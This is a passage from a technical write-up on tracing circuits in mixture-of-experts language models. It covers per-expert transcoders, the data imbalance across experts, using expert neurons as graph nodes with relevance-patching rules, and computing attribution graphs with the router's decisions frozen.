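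In the toy layer, a perfect transcoder for expert 2 needs one feature with encoder (0, 1). B's edge into this feature is 1 and A's is 0. The feature's edge to the target is 0.269 × 1 × 3 = 0.807, which equals expert 2's contribution in the original layer.

The error term also splits by expert, into parts $g_i\,(E_i(x) - \mathrm{TC}_i(x))$, so a graph with one error node per selected expert shows which experts the transcoders reproduce badly. Each selected expert needs a bias node too, because the total decoder bias is now $\sum g_i\,b^i_{dec}$, which changes with the routing, whereas a whole-layer transcoder adds the same bias on every token.

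### Raw or gated outputs as the training target

The simplest loss compares the transcoder with the expert's raw output on the tokens where the expert runs. All those tokens then count equally, even though the layer multiplies any error by the gate weight before adding it to the residual stream. A weighted loss corrects for this:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \sum_{x\,:\,i\in S(x)} g_i(x)^2\,\lVert E_i(x) - \mathrm{TC}_i(x)\rVert^2$$

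An error on a token with a gate weight of 0.4 now counts 16 times as much as the same error at 0.1. The target is still the raw output, so the features don't have to represent the gate weight.

Training the transcoder to predict the gated output $g_i E_i$ is worse than training it to predict $E_i$ alone. Under the softmax, the gate weight $g_i$ depends on the scores of the other selected experts, and the features would have to approximate that dependence. The dictionary would then mix routing with content again, which separate transcoders are supposed to avoid. Multiplying the transcoder's output by $g_i$ would also count the gate weight twice.

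The weighted loss has a drawback for circuit tracing because it gives the least weight to tokens on which the expert was barely selected. These tokens matter most when removing a feature brings a new expert into the layer, since that expert usually ranks last among the selected experts.

One can also train all the transcoders together on the layer's summed output. One expert's transcoder could then compensate for another's mistakes. This might make the sum more accurate, but the features would no longer describe what their own expert computes.

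### How much data each expert gets

If the router spreads tokens evenly, the fraction of tokens each expert runs on is the number of selected experts divided by the total. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects 8 of 256 routed experts, according to a copy of its model card, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF*, so each would run on 3.1% of the tokens, or about 31 million per billion. The other models in the table are those that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) uses in its experiments.

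| Model | Routed experts selected | Share per expert | Tokens per expert, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 31 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 63 million |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 9.4% | 94 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 125 million |

Hanna and Ameisen report that ordinary transcoders train on up to billions of tokens. Giving every expert in Qwen3.6 a billion tokens would require running 32 billion tokens through the model.

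But a smaller dictionary needs less data. In a whole-layer transcoder with 262,144 features, 32 of them active on each token, a feature fires about 60,000 times on average over 490 million tokens. If the same features are divided among 256 experts, each expert has 1,024. With eight experts selected per token and four features active in each, an expert runs on an average of only 15 million tokens, but its features still fire about 60,000 times on average. Splitting the dictionary therefore doesn't reduce the average amount of data per feature. The shortage comes from uneven load across experts and from any features that several experts have to learn separately.

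Load can be quite uneven. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) explains that only selected experts receive training signal, so early imbalances can leave some experts with little training while the router keeps choosing others. Developers counter this by adding a loss that rewards even use or by adjusting a bias on each expert's score. These methods balance load over the model's own training text, so someone who trains transcoders only on English web pages may still find that experts for code or other languages hardly run. An expert selected on 0.1% of tokens gets 1 million per billion, and would need about 31 billion tokens of the same text to reach the balanced figure.

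Rarely used experts may also be some of the more interesting ones. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained toy models with ten experts each and counted how many features each expert represented without mixing them with others. Experts with more of these features ran less often on arbitrary inputs, but when those features were present, their use nearly always rose far more than other experts' did. If large models behave the same way, a general corpus provides the least data for the most specialised experts, and adding targeted text would help more than adding general text.

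### Features and parameters in one layer

Each expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 512 neurons and reads and writes vectors of 2,048 numbers. Its three weight matrices contain about 3.1 million parameters, so the 256 routed experts in one layer have about 805 million. A transcoder with $n$ features has $2 \times 2{,}048 \times n$ parameters, not counting biases. The table gives the totals for one layer. The last column assumes a billion tokens routed evenly across the experts, with four active features per selected expert.

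| Features per expert | Features per neuron | Features in the layer | Parameters in the layer | Average firings per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2 | 262,144 | 1.07 billion | 122,000 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 524,288 | 2.15 billion | 61,000 |
| 16,384 | 32 | 4,194,304 | 17.2 billion | 7,600 |

The transcoders in the middle row meet the minimum of four features per neuron that Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend. Together they take as much storage as a whole-layer transcoder of equal total width, but they need less computation because each token uses only the encoders of eight experts, or 16,384 features instead of 524,288.

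Lasy and colleagues present evidence that each expert specialises in a collection of unrelated, fine-grained features rather than a single topic. A dictionary for one expert may therefore need nearly as much variety as one for a small dense MLP, so choosing a narrow dictionary would be risky.

### A test on Gemma 4

In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained transcoders of this kind on the 15th of Gemma 4 26B-A4B's 30 layers. Each of the 128 routed experts got 512 features, at most four of which could be active for a given token. Each token was routed to eight experts, so it had 4,096 candidate features and used up to 32. The loss was the gate-weighted one above, divided by the total variance. Training used 10 million tokens of web text, an average of 625,000 per expert.

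They compared this with three other ways of assigning outputs to dictionaries. Two used the expert's rank, so one dictionary predicted the output of each token's highest-scoring expert, another predicted the second-highest's, and so on. The third kept 128 dictionaries but reshuffled which expert each belonged to for every sequence of text.

| Dictionaries assigned by | Dictionaries × features | Variance explained |
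|---|---|---|
| Expert | 128 × 512 | 0.432 |
| Rank, same total size | 8 × 8,192 | 0.347 |
| Rank, same width per dictionary | 8 × 512 | 0.371 |
| Expert, reshuffled for every sequence | 128 × 512 | 0.118 |

Knowing the expert helps, and the three random seeds gave nearly identical results. Bistras and Johnson point out that part of the advantage comes from the architecture. An expert with 704 neurons can write in at most 704 of the residual stream's 2,816 dimensions, so a dictionary tied to one expert has a smaller space to cover. They did not measure how much this contributes.

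The wide rank dictionaries also did worse than the narrow ones, even though a wider dictionary can represent everything a narrower one can. This suggests the wide dictionaries had too little training or poorly chosen settings. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge that longer training or separate tuning might improve them, and describe their comparison as one of early sample efficiency.

The experiment did not compare per-expert transcoders with a whole-layer transcoder trained on the summed output, so it does not settle which construction is better. The per-expert transcoders also explained only about 43% of the variance in the expert outputs, and the rest would go into error nodes. Their dictionaries had 512 features for 704 neurons, far below the recommended width, so larger ones might do much better. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether people can interpret the features, how the replacement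 affects the model's predictions, or whether interventions on features have the expected effects. Training also took 10–16% longer than for the wide rank dictionaries, so the computational saving did not appear in practice.

### Three failures to expect

**Dead features in rare experts.** A dead feature never activates. In a transcoder for a rarely selected expert, many features may stop activating early and then get too few tokens to recover. The expert then has few feature nodes and a large error node in the graph. Dead features should be counted over only the tokens routed to the expert. Suppose a feature counts as dead after ten million tokens of any kind without activation. An expert selected on 0.1% of tokens runs only 10,000 times in that window, so a working but uncommon feature would often be counted as dead.

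**The same feature in several experts.** If the router sends tokens about a concept to several experts, each of their transcoders may learn a feature for it. An effect of 6 on a single token might be split across three nodes with edges of 2 each, and pruning could remove all three. The concept might also appear in expert 12 on one prompt and expert 87 on another, so turning off one copy would not turn off the concept. Some copies will be correct, because the experts may do overlapping work. Two features with similar encoders but different decoders aren't duplicates, since their experts read the same thing but write different things. Bistras and Johnson did not measure duplication, but it is common in the Switch sparse autoencoder, a related method discussed below.

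**Poor predictions on unfamiliar tokens.** Training a transcoder only on its expert's own tokens does not ensure that it is accurate on others. Suppose that $x_2$ was 0 on every token where expert 3 in the toy example ran. Encoders (1, 0) and (1, −1) would fit this data equally well. On the input (2, 1), however, the first gives an activation of 2 and the second an activation of 1. The target would therefore receive −4 from the transcoder with the first encoder, which matches the real expert, but −2 with the second.

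This problem is worst when an experimenter forces an expert to run on a token that the router would not have sent to it. If the experimenter instead removes a feature and lets the router choose again, the new input at least lies in the region where the router selects the new expert. It may still be unlike any input that ordinary text produces, and it often lies near the edge of that region, where training gave inputs little weight.

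The local replacement model has error terms only for the experts that ran originally. A newly selected expert has none, so its transcoder's prediction enters the layer uncorrected. With transcoders as inaccurate as those in the Gemma 4 test, the result would mix the real effect of switching experts with a large approximation error. To avoid this, one can run the real expert on the new input and use its output, or add the missing error term.

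### Possible remedies

Researchers do not appear to have tested any of the following on per-expert transcoders, although there is some related evidence.

- **Run unselected experts on extra tokens.** The experts ranked 9th to 16th on each token are good candidates, because small interventions are most likely to bring them in. Including them would double the average data per expert. An unselected expert has no gate weight, so the builder must choose one, such as the weight it would have if it replaced the eighth expert. The cost is that some features will describe behaviour that the model never uses.
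- **Collect more text for rare experts.** The builder can run a larger or more varied corpus and save only the tokens that go to experts short of data. Since the router's decision is available before the later layers run, the model can stop at the layer in question.
- **Start from the expert's neurons.** In the whole-layer transcoders of Shabalin and Piotrowski, firing frequency became a weaker predictor of which neurons the dictionary represented when training started from neurons (an AUC of 0.63, down from 0.79). Rare experts might benefit in the same way.
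- **Choose active features across experts.** Allowing four features per expert gives an expert with a tiny gate weight as many as the dominant one. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) instead picks the largest activations across all active experts in a sparse autoencoder. For transcoders, the ranking could use activation times gate weight, although one expert's features could then push out another's.
- **Group similar experts.** Eight experts sharing a transcoder would provide it with eight times as much data. But if two of them run on the same token, the transcoder receives one input and has to predict two different outputs. The reshuffled dictionaries in the Gemma 4 test had an extreme form of this problem and explained only 0.118 of the variance. A shared transcoder therefore needs some part that depends on the expert.
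- **Share the encoder and give each expert its own decoder.** All tokens would then train the same features, and a concept would need only one encoder. Full decoders are expensive, though. With 32,768 shared features, the 256 decoders in one Qwen3.6 layer would have 17 billion parameters.

Someone who wants to explain only a few prompts can also train transcoders for just the experts those prompts use. In graphs for 23 short prompts on Gemma 4, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the top two routed experts accounted for more than half of a layer's routed influence, so a few good transcoders might cover much of it. Those graphs used neurons, though, and influence might not be as concentrated with transcoder features.

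### Replacements that learn their own gates

Several other methods combine sparse dictionaries with experts and gates. They were designed for dense models and learn new gates, so their experts have no connection to those of an MoE model.

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides one large sparse autoencoder into smaller ones. A trained router sends each vector to the autoencoder to which it assigns the highest probability, and an additional loss encourages equal use. On GPT-2 small, this method often matched the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder while using about a tenth of the training compute. With the same number of features it did worse, and duplicate features are a likely reason. Between 5% and 10% of its features had a near-copy, with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.9, while the ordinary autoencoder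 had essentially none.

Switching reduced quality more for MLP outputs than for the residual stream. In layer 2 of GPT-2, it lowered the recovered fraction of the model's performance from 0.888 to 0.701 for MLP outputs, but only from 0.997 to 0.996 for the residual stream. Mudide and colleagues also warn that duplicated features could complicate circuit discovery. Their method reconstructs a vector from itself, so it would have to be modified to work as a transcoder.

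Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace an MLP with gated linear maps:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_t V_t\,x$$

Each transform $t$ has a gate, which opens when the input matches $e_t$, and a matrix $U_tV_t$ of limited rank. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, but a transform can write in different directions for different inputs, so one transform can replace many features. Addition motivated this design because transcoders represented it with separate features for cases such as 6 + 9, like entries in a lookup table.

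On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had lower error at equal sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. On an 18-layer research model, the mixtures' local slopes also matched the MLP's more closely than the transcoders' did. Lindsey and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

A transform has no fixed decoder direction, so the usual edge formula doesn't apply to it. Instead, the nodes are features from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, and transforms label the edges between them. With the gate frozen, a source feature with activation $a_s$ and decoder $d_s$ contributes $\phi_t\,a_s\,(e_{tgt}^{\top} U_tV_t\,d_s)$ through the transform to a target feature with encoder $e_{tgt}$, much as it would through an attention head. Some transforms performed recognisable computations, but others seemed redundant, such as a "France"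 transform linking a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

Mixture of Decoders, from Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, is similar but avoids limiting the rank. It computes a dense hidden vector $z$ and passes it through a few of many thousands of linear decoders:

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = \sum_n a_n\,W_n^{\top} z, \qquad W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$$

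A learned gate sets the coefficients $a_n$, most of which are zero. All the decoders share the matrix $D$, and each has its own vector $c_n$ that rescales the output coordinates. For one layer of GPT-2, 21,490 independent decoders would have about 51 billion parameters, but the shared version has 38 million in total.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on four dense models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, it preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders and skip transcoders did, and few of its experts were dead. But in an attribution graph, it has the same difficulty as the linear transforms, because each decoder's output depends on the dense vector $z$.

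Either method could replace a whole MoE layer. Gates that switch between linear maps are closer to what such a layer does than fixed decoder directions are. But the learned gates might not match the router's choices, and neither study tested this.

The expert-specific decoders above would need fewer parameters if they shared a matrix, as in Mixture of Decoders. The model's own router would choose the experts, all of them would share one sparse dictionary, and each would rescale the dictionary's output with its own vector $c_i$. For the 256 experts in a Qwen3.6 layer, these vectors add only 524,288 parameters to the shared dictionary. However, an expert has to use the same 2,048 scaling factors for every feature, so two experts that respond to the same features in unrelated ways would not fit this form. Whether real experts fit it closely enough is untested.

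## Using the experts' own neurons as graph nodes

Attribution graphs can also use every active neuron of every selected expert as a node, instead of transcoder features. Each neuron's output direction serves as its decoder direction. This approach needs no training, so it avoids the shortage of training data for rarely used experts. The nodes' contributions also add up exactly to the layer's output, as long as the graph includes all of them. However, the attribution method has to handle each neuron's nonlinearity, and the neurons weren't trained to be interpretable.

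The graph also has many nodes. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B runs 4,608 neurons per layer on each token, or about 184,000 across its 40 layers, so a ten-token prompt has about 1.8 million. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who compared neurons with transcoders, recommend keeping about the 64 strongest neurons per layer. The contribution of the rest goes into an error node, which can be large. In the dense Gemma 3 4B, pruning neurons this way left more than 100% of the output's variance unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the average. Adding a trained linear correction brought the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but it still reconstructed the output less accurately than they did.

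### The relevance rule for a gated neuron

The edges come from a rule called relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues adapted in *RelP* (2025) from layer-wise relevance propagation. That older method passes a network's output score backward and divides it among the inputs of each layer. RelP changes only the gradients, not the forward pass. Like the transcoder procedure, it holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values. Gated neurons need two further steps.

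The neuron's two linear readings are $p = w^{gate}\cdot x$ and $q = w^{up}\cdot x$. With the common SiLU nonlinearity, which multiplies a number by its sigmoid, the activation is $a = p\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(p)\,q$.

1. Hold the sigmoid at its recorded value, $c$. The activation becomes $a = c\,p\,q$.
2. Halve the gradient through each of the two remaining factors. This is the half rule. Without it, the attributions would add up to $2a$, because the input enters the product once through $p$ and once through $q$.

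The neuron then has an encoder direction for this one token:

$$\hat{e} = \tfrac{c}{2}\,\big(q\,w^{gate} + p\,w^{up}\big), \qquad \hat{e}\cdot x = a$$

The usual edge formula applies with $\hat{e}$ in place of the transcoder's encoder, and the incoming edges sum to the activation itself. When $p$ and $q$ are positive and similar in size, $\hat{e}$ points roughly along $w^{up} + w^{gate}$, the effective encoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared with transcoder features. But the exact direction of $\hat{e}$ changes from token to token, so connections are harder to study from the weights alone than with transcoders.

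Suppose that $w^{gate}$ is (1, 0), $w^{up}$ is (0, 1), and the input is again (2, 1), with feature A contributing the 2 and feature B the 1. Then $p = 2$, $q = 1$, $c = 0.881$ and $a = 1.762$. The half rule divides the activation equally between A and B, so each gets an edge of 0.881. Removing either feature, however, would reduce the activation to zero, a fall of 1.762. An edge is therefore the share of the present activation assigned to a source, and removing that source may have a much larger effect.

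As with transcoder features, an edge between two neurons excludes paths through the MLPs between them, so the backward pass has to stop at each of these MLPs.

The rule approximates the effects of interventions far better than ordinary gradients do. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with activation patching, which replaces some of the model's activations with those from a different prompt and measures the change in the output. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 with RelP and 0.006 with the gradient method. The test used 100 prompt pairs from one task, identifying who receives an object, and the gains were smaller for attention outputs.

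### The rule for an expert with a gate weight

A neuron in a routed expert has one more factor. Neuron $m$ of expert $i$ adds $g_i\,a_{i,m}\,d_{i,m}$ to the layer's output, where $g_i$ is the router's gate weight for the expert. (The neuron's own gate, $w^{gate}$, is unrelated to it.) With frozen routing, $g_i$ is a constant and the outgoing edge is

$$A_{(i,m)\to t} = g_i\,a_{i,m}\,d_{i,m}^{\top}\,J\,\hat{e}_t$$

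As with per-expert transcoders, the incoming edges don't change. If the neuron above belongs to an expert with a gate weight of 0.269 and the target reads its output direction at full strength, the outgoing edge is 0.269 × 1.762 = 0.474.

Alternatively, the builder can treat $g_i E_i(x)$ as another product and apply the half rule again. The neuron's edge is then 0.237, and the other 0.237 goes to the gate weight. The gate weight's half needs its own node or a route back to the router scores, because the edges no longer add up if the builder drops it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list rules for normalisation, attention, activation functions and multiplicative gates, but no specific rule for a router.

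The choice also changes how routed experts compare with a shared expert, which usually has no gate weight and so would keep its full edges. If the shared expert and the routed experts contributed equally to a target, the second version would give the shared expert twice as much attribution.

### Sparse neuron circuits in dense models

The main evidence that neurons can serve as nodes, despite long being considered too mixed in meaning, comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, chooses the verb after a subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For each type of sentence, they ranked the neurons by attribution on 300 sentence pairs and tested the ranking on 40 others. When they set all but about 200 of the MLP neurons to their average activations, the model kept almost all of its preference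 for the correct verb form, and when they set only those 200 to their averages, it lost almost all of that preference.

The result depends on what counts as a neuron. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which gave circuits about 100 times larger than those built from the hidden activations inside the MLP. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden activation separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons during training, whereas nothing favours one set of axes in the output.

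This may also explain an apparently contrary result. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on a similar task, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. They built neuron circuits in the same way as the earlier comparisons. Pythia-70M is also over 100 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference could come from the choice of coordinates, the model or both.

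Arora and colleagues then traced how the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 by hand and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, scaling one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

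These interventions are good evidence that the neurons matter, but the graph is harder to read than one might expect from the 23 selected neurons. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons from all their graphs by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They expect the sparsity of MoE models to help, but they tested only dense models.

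### How influence is spread in Gemma 4

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the method to Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They built RelP neuron graphs for 23 short prompts covering code, languages other than English, factual recall, sequences and arithmetic. For each layer, they added up the influence of each expert's nodes.

They summarised the result with the Gini index, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and close to 1 when a single expert has nearly all of it. The index averaged 0.92, compared with the 0.62 it would have been if each node's influence had been spread evenly over the eight experts active on its token. Among 128 experts, an index of 0.92 corresponds to 10 experts sharing the influence equally while the others have none, and 0.62 corresponds to about 49 experts sharing it this way.

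A layer with only a few nodes left after pruning will look concentrated whatever the model does. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore repeated the calculation for layers with at least 20 routed nodes in every graph, and the gap remained (0.88 against 0.55). But the comparison doesn't show whether the concentration comes from whole experts or from individual neurons. If a single neuron dominated a layer, its expert would dominate too, even if the expert's other neurons did nothing. Reassigning neurons at random among the active experts would show how much concentration arises this way. Unequal gate weights would also produce some concentration.

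There is weaker evidence that an expert's neurons work together. In a handful of graphs for two Qwen models, Shabalin and Piotrowski saw that many layers had one dominant expert whose neurons responded to similar themes. They present this as a preliminary observation from manual inspection.

The concentration applies only to the routed experts, which are the smaller part of the graph. The shared expert held more than half of the influence in most layers, and pruning removed every routed node in the last five layers, 25 to 29. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the formulation of attribution graphs may be at fault, or that the routed experts may matter less in some layers.

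The method itself could produce the first outcome. Their description of the Gemma 4 graphs doesn't specify how they handled gate weights. If they applied the half rule there, the routed neurons would have lost half of their attribution while the shared expert kept all of its own. Pruning could also hide a real contribution. The eight selected experts have 5,632 neurons between them, and many small effects could add up to a large one even if each is too small to survive pruning.

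Replacing the routed output of layers 25 to 29 with its average could decide between the explanations. If the model's predictions on these prompts barely change, the routed experts matter little there. If the predictions change a lot, the graphs are missing something. Shabalin and Piotrowski report no such test for Gemma 4. Until someone runs it, the absence of routed nodes from a late layer is poor evidence that the layer's experts were irrelevant.

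### Whether expert neurons are readable

In dense models, how readable a neuron is depends on how strongly it fires. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and had it match another excerpt to the correct unit. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations. A neuron in a graph may be active at any level on a given prompt, so a label based on its strongest examples can be wrong for that prompt.

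The most direct evidence on expert neurons is Shabalin and Piotrowski's test on 1,500 two-word phrases. The table adds results for Qwen 3 4B to the match rates given earlier. The middle column gives the range, over the first six layers, of the average AUC for distinguishing a phrase from texts with only one of its words in place.

| Units | AUC of best single unit | Strongest example contains the phrase |
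|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (dense), neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B (dense), neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, routed neurons | 0.873–0.957 | 20.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.977–0.992 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.964–0.988 | 75.6% |

The routed neurons match the phrases almost as often as the Qwen 3 4B transcoder does. A second set of Gemma 4 neurons, probably those of the shared expert, matched only 0.9% of the time. This is a problem for neuron graphs because the shared expert carries most of the influence in most layers.

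Part of the advantage could come from having more candidates in the search for the best unit. A Gemma 4 layer has about 90,000 routed neurons, nearly nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Why a specific neuron exists doesn't matter to someone reading a graph. But the test shows only that such neurons exist for a fifth of the phrases, and the typical neuron in a graph may be much less specific.

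*The Expert Strikes Back* covers more models, 12 in total, and tests 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. It uses sparse probes, simple classifiers that read only $k$ neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, that concept isn't spread over many. Expert neurons often came close to their best score at $k = 1$, whereas dense models needed more neurons. The MoE model OLMoE, with 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, so total size alone doesn't explain the gap. Models that run a smaller fraction of their experts tended to score higher. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%.

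However, the design favours MoE models in two ways. First, an MoE model's score comes from the best expert in any layer, while a dense model's comes from the best layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore has 128 candidates per layer instead of one. Second, each probe uses only the tokens routed to its expert. Out of 5,000 tokens, an average expert in that model would get about 310, with fewer than 80 left for testing, so some experts will score well by luck.

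The study set the balance between tokens with and without the concept before selecting the tokens routed to each expert, so routing can also upset that balance. If 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a probe that always predicts that the concept is present gets an F1 score of 0.95. The trend across models is still suggestive, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. A successful probe also doesn't show that the neuron responds only to that concept.

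Theoretical support for this approach is only indirect. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* compares toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions, either in one dense block or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this figure fell as the number of experts rose. The networks with experts had somewhat higher reconstruction error than the dense one, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

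The study calls this greater "monosemanticity", meaning that features overlap less, not that each has its own neuron. The toy networks couldn't show that each feature has its own neuron, because their hidden layers are linear and one can rotate all the hidden directions together without changing the output. The results make it plausible that an expert has fewer features to untangle, but they don't show whether its neurons are the right units.

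At first sight, the results of Mankash and colleagues suggest the opposite. They trained small dense, standard MoE and Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) models on 10 billion tokens each. A language model then used passages that activated individual coordinates to describe them, and a specificity score measured how much better each description fitted its own coordinate than others. The standard MoE scored 0.268, below the dense model's 0.375, while MoWE scored 0.523.

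These scores are for the coordinates of the layer's output, where the outputs of all selected experts are added together, not for the neurons inside the experts. The scores and the large output-coordinate circuits that Arora and colleagues found are a reason to place nodes before an expert's output matrix. MoWE avoids the overlap between experts by giving each one its own output coordinate, but it requires training a new model and had a higher prediction loss than the standard MoE (2.417 against 2.22). The comparison of specificity used one checkpoint per design, and the largest model had 364 million parameters.

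### A whole expert as one node

Merging all of an expert's neurons into one node makes the graph much smaller. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would have 360 nodes per token, nine for each of its 40 layers, instead of about 184,000 neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues for this level of description. If an expert's neurons are fairly specific and the router sends it only related tokens, the expert as a whole should perform a recognisable task. The study used a language model to label hundreds of experts and tested the labels on new text. It describes experts as narrow specialists, with tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

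Outgoing edges are easy to define. The expert writes the vector $g_i E_i(x)$, and its edge to a target is the sum of its neurons' edges. The difficulty is with the incoming ones. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ through expert $i$ is

$$\sum_m \big(a_s\,d_s^{\top} J\,\hat{e}_{i,m}\big)\,\big(g_i\,d_{i,m}^{\top} J\,\hat{e}_t\big)$$

Each neuron links what it reads to what it writes, and merging an expert's neurons into a single node loses these links. Suppose one neuron reads A and writes to target P, while another reads B and writes to target Q. The merged node has edges from A and B and edges to P and Q, so the graph shows a path from A to Q, although A has no effect on Q. Merging can also hide large effects that mostly cancel. If one neuron contributes 5 to a target and another contributes −4, the expert's edge to that target is 1, and pruning may remove it.

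How much this matters depends on how closely related the features within each expert are, and the evidence on that conflicts. If experts are collections of unrelated features, as Lasy and colleagues describe, false paths would be common. The shared expert is difficult to label under either view because routing doesn't assign it a particular task.

A graph builder can keep most of the benefit of merging each expert's neurons into one node by first computing all edges and paths between neurons, then grouping the neurons by expert only for display. The reader can then open an expert to see which of its neurons connect a source to a target. In MoWE, merging would cause no false paths within a layer, because each expert in the trained models writes a single number to one fixed coordinate.

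## Computing the attribution graph with the router's decisions frozen

Freezing the routing means holding the recorded expert selection and gate weights constant while computing the graph. This is necessary when the nodes are per-expert transcoder features or expert neurons. With a whole-layer transcoder, the replacement model has no router, so this step is unnecessary.

### The procedure in order

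1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, as for a dense model. For every MoE layer and token, also record the layer's input, the selected experts, their gate weights and their outputs before weighting.
2. Run each selected expert's transcoder on the recorded input. Its active features become nodes. Experts that did not run get no nodes.
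3. Give each selected expert an error node, which is its gate weight times the difference between its real output and its transcoder's output. Add a node for the transcoder's bias, also multiplied by the gate weight.
4. Put the recorded selection and gate weights in place of the router, so that both are constants.
5. Choose the logits to explain. The *circuit-tracer* library takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already covers 95% of the probability.
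6. For each of these logits and each feature, run a backward pass that starts from the target's encoder and stops at the output of every earlier MLP or MoE layer. At each location, take the dot product of the resulting vector with what each source wrote there, including its gate weight.
7. Check that the edges into each target add up to its pre-activation. Then prune.

In a graph of neurons, the neurons replace the transcoder features in steps 2 and 3. The builder then needs an error node only if they drop the weaker neurons.

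The routing records are small. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers and selects eight routed experts in each, which makes 320 expert indices and 320 gate weights per token. Saving the selection is also safer than recomputing it in a later run, because a rounding difference can swap two experts whose scores are nearly equal.

Pruning works as it does for dense models. Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the logits, whether direct or through other nodes. By default, *circuit-tracer* keeps enough nodes to cover 80% of the influence and enough edges to cover 98%. The edges have to include the gate weights before pruning. Otherwise, a feature in an expert with a gate weight of 0.05 would look 20 times as influential as it is. The exact sums hold only for the full graph, so the check in step 7 also has to come before pruning.

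### Why the edges add up again

Let $\bar g_i$ be the recorded gate weight of expert $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the difference between the expert's output and its transcoder's. The routed part of the layer's output is then

$$y_{routed} = \sum_{i\in S}\bar g_i\Big(\sum_m z_{i,m}\,d_{i,m} + b^i_{dec} + \epsilon_i\Big)$$

Each term is a constant times a single node's output vector, so by the same argument as for dense models, the frozen path to a later target is linear and the edges into the target sum to its pre-activation $h_t$.

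In the toy layer, A reaches the target through a feature of expert 1, which contributes 1.462, and B reaches it through a feature of expert 2, which contributes 0.807. The two paths supply all of the 2.269 that the target receives.

In code, stopping the backward pass at the layer's summed output blocks gradients through both the router and the experts. If it is stopped only at each expert's output, the gradient still passes through the gate weights into the router. In the toy example, this mistake would add a direct edge of −0.393 from A to the target and one of +0.197 from B. The target's incoming edges would then sum to 2.072 instead of 2.269, so the check in step 7 would catch the error.

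### How this compares with frozen attention

Freezing the router's decisions keeps the graph from showing how words affect routing, just as freezing attention patterns keeps it from showing how words affect attention. A word that acts mainly by changing the router's decisions would be as hard to see in an MoE graph as "National" is in the acronym example of Ameisen and colleagues.

Freezing the router's decisions is a stronger assumption than freezing attention patterns, for two reasons. First, ordinary softmax attention gives every earlier position some weight, so even a position with very little weight still has a weak path in the graph. An unselected expert has a weight of exactly zero and the model never computes its output, so the graph omits the expert that would take over if the router's scores changed slightly. Second, a recorded attention pattern stays roughly right after a small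 change to the input, but a recorded expert selection may be badly wrong if the change causes one expert to replace another.

Experts are still nonlinear with the router's decisions frozen, so a route through an expert must pass through a feature or neuron node, while a route through an attention head can be part of the path $J$.

### What to record for different gates

So far the gate weights have been a softmax over the selected scores. *The Expert Strikes Back* defines them more loosely, as positive weights derived from the scores, for instance by a softmax over some or all of the experts. The edges depend heavily on the formula. The table shows the results of four versions on the toy layer, with experts 1 and 2 selected each time.

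| Gate | Weights of experts 1 and 2 | From A | From B | Target receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the selected experts | 0.731, 0.269 | 1.462 | 0.807 | 2.269 |
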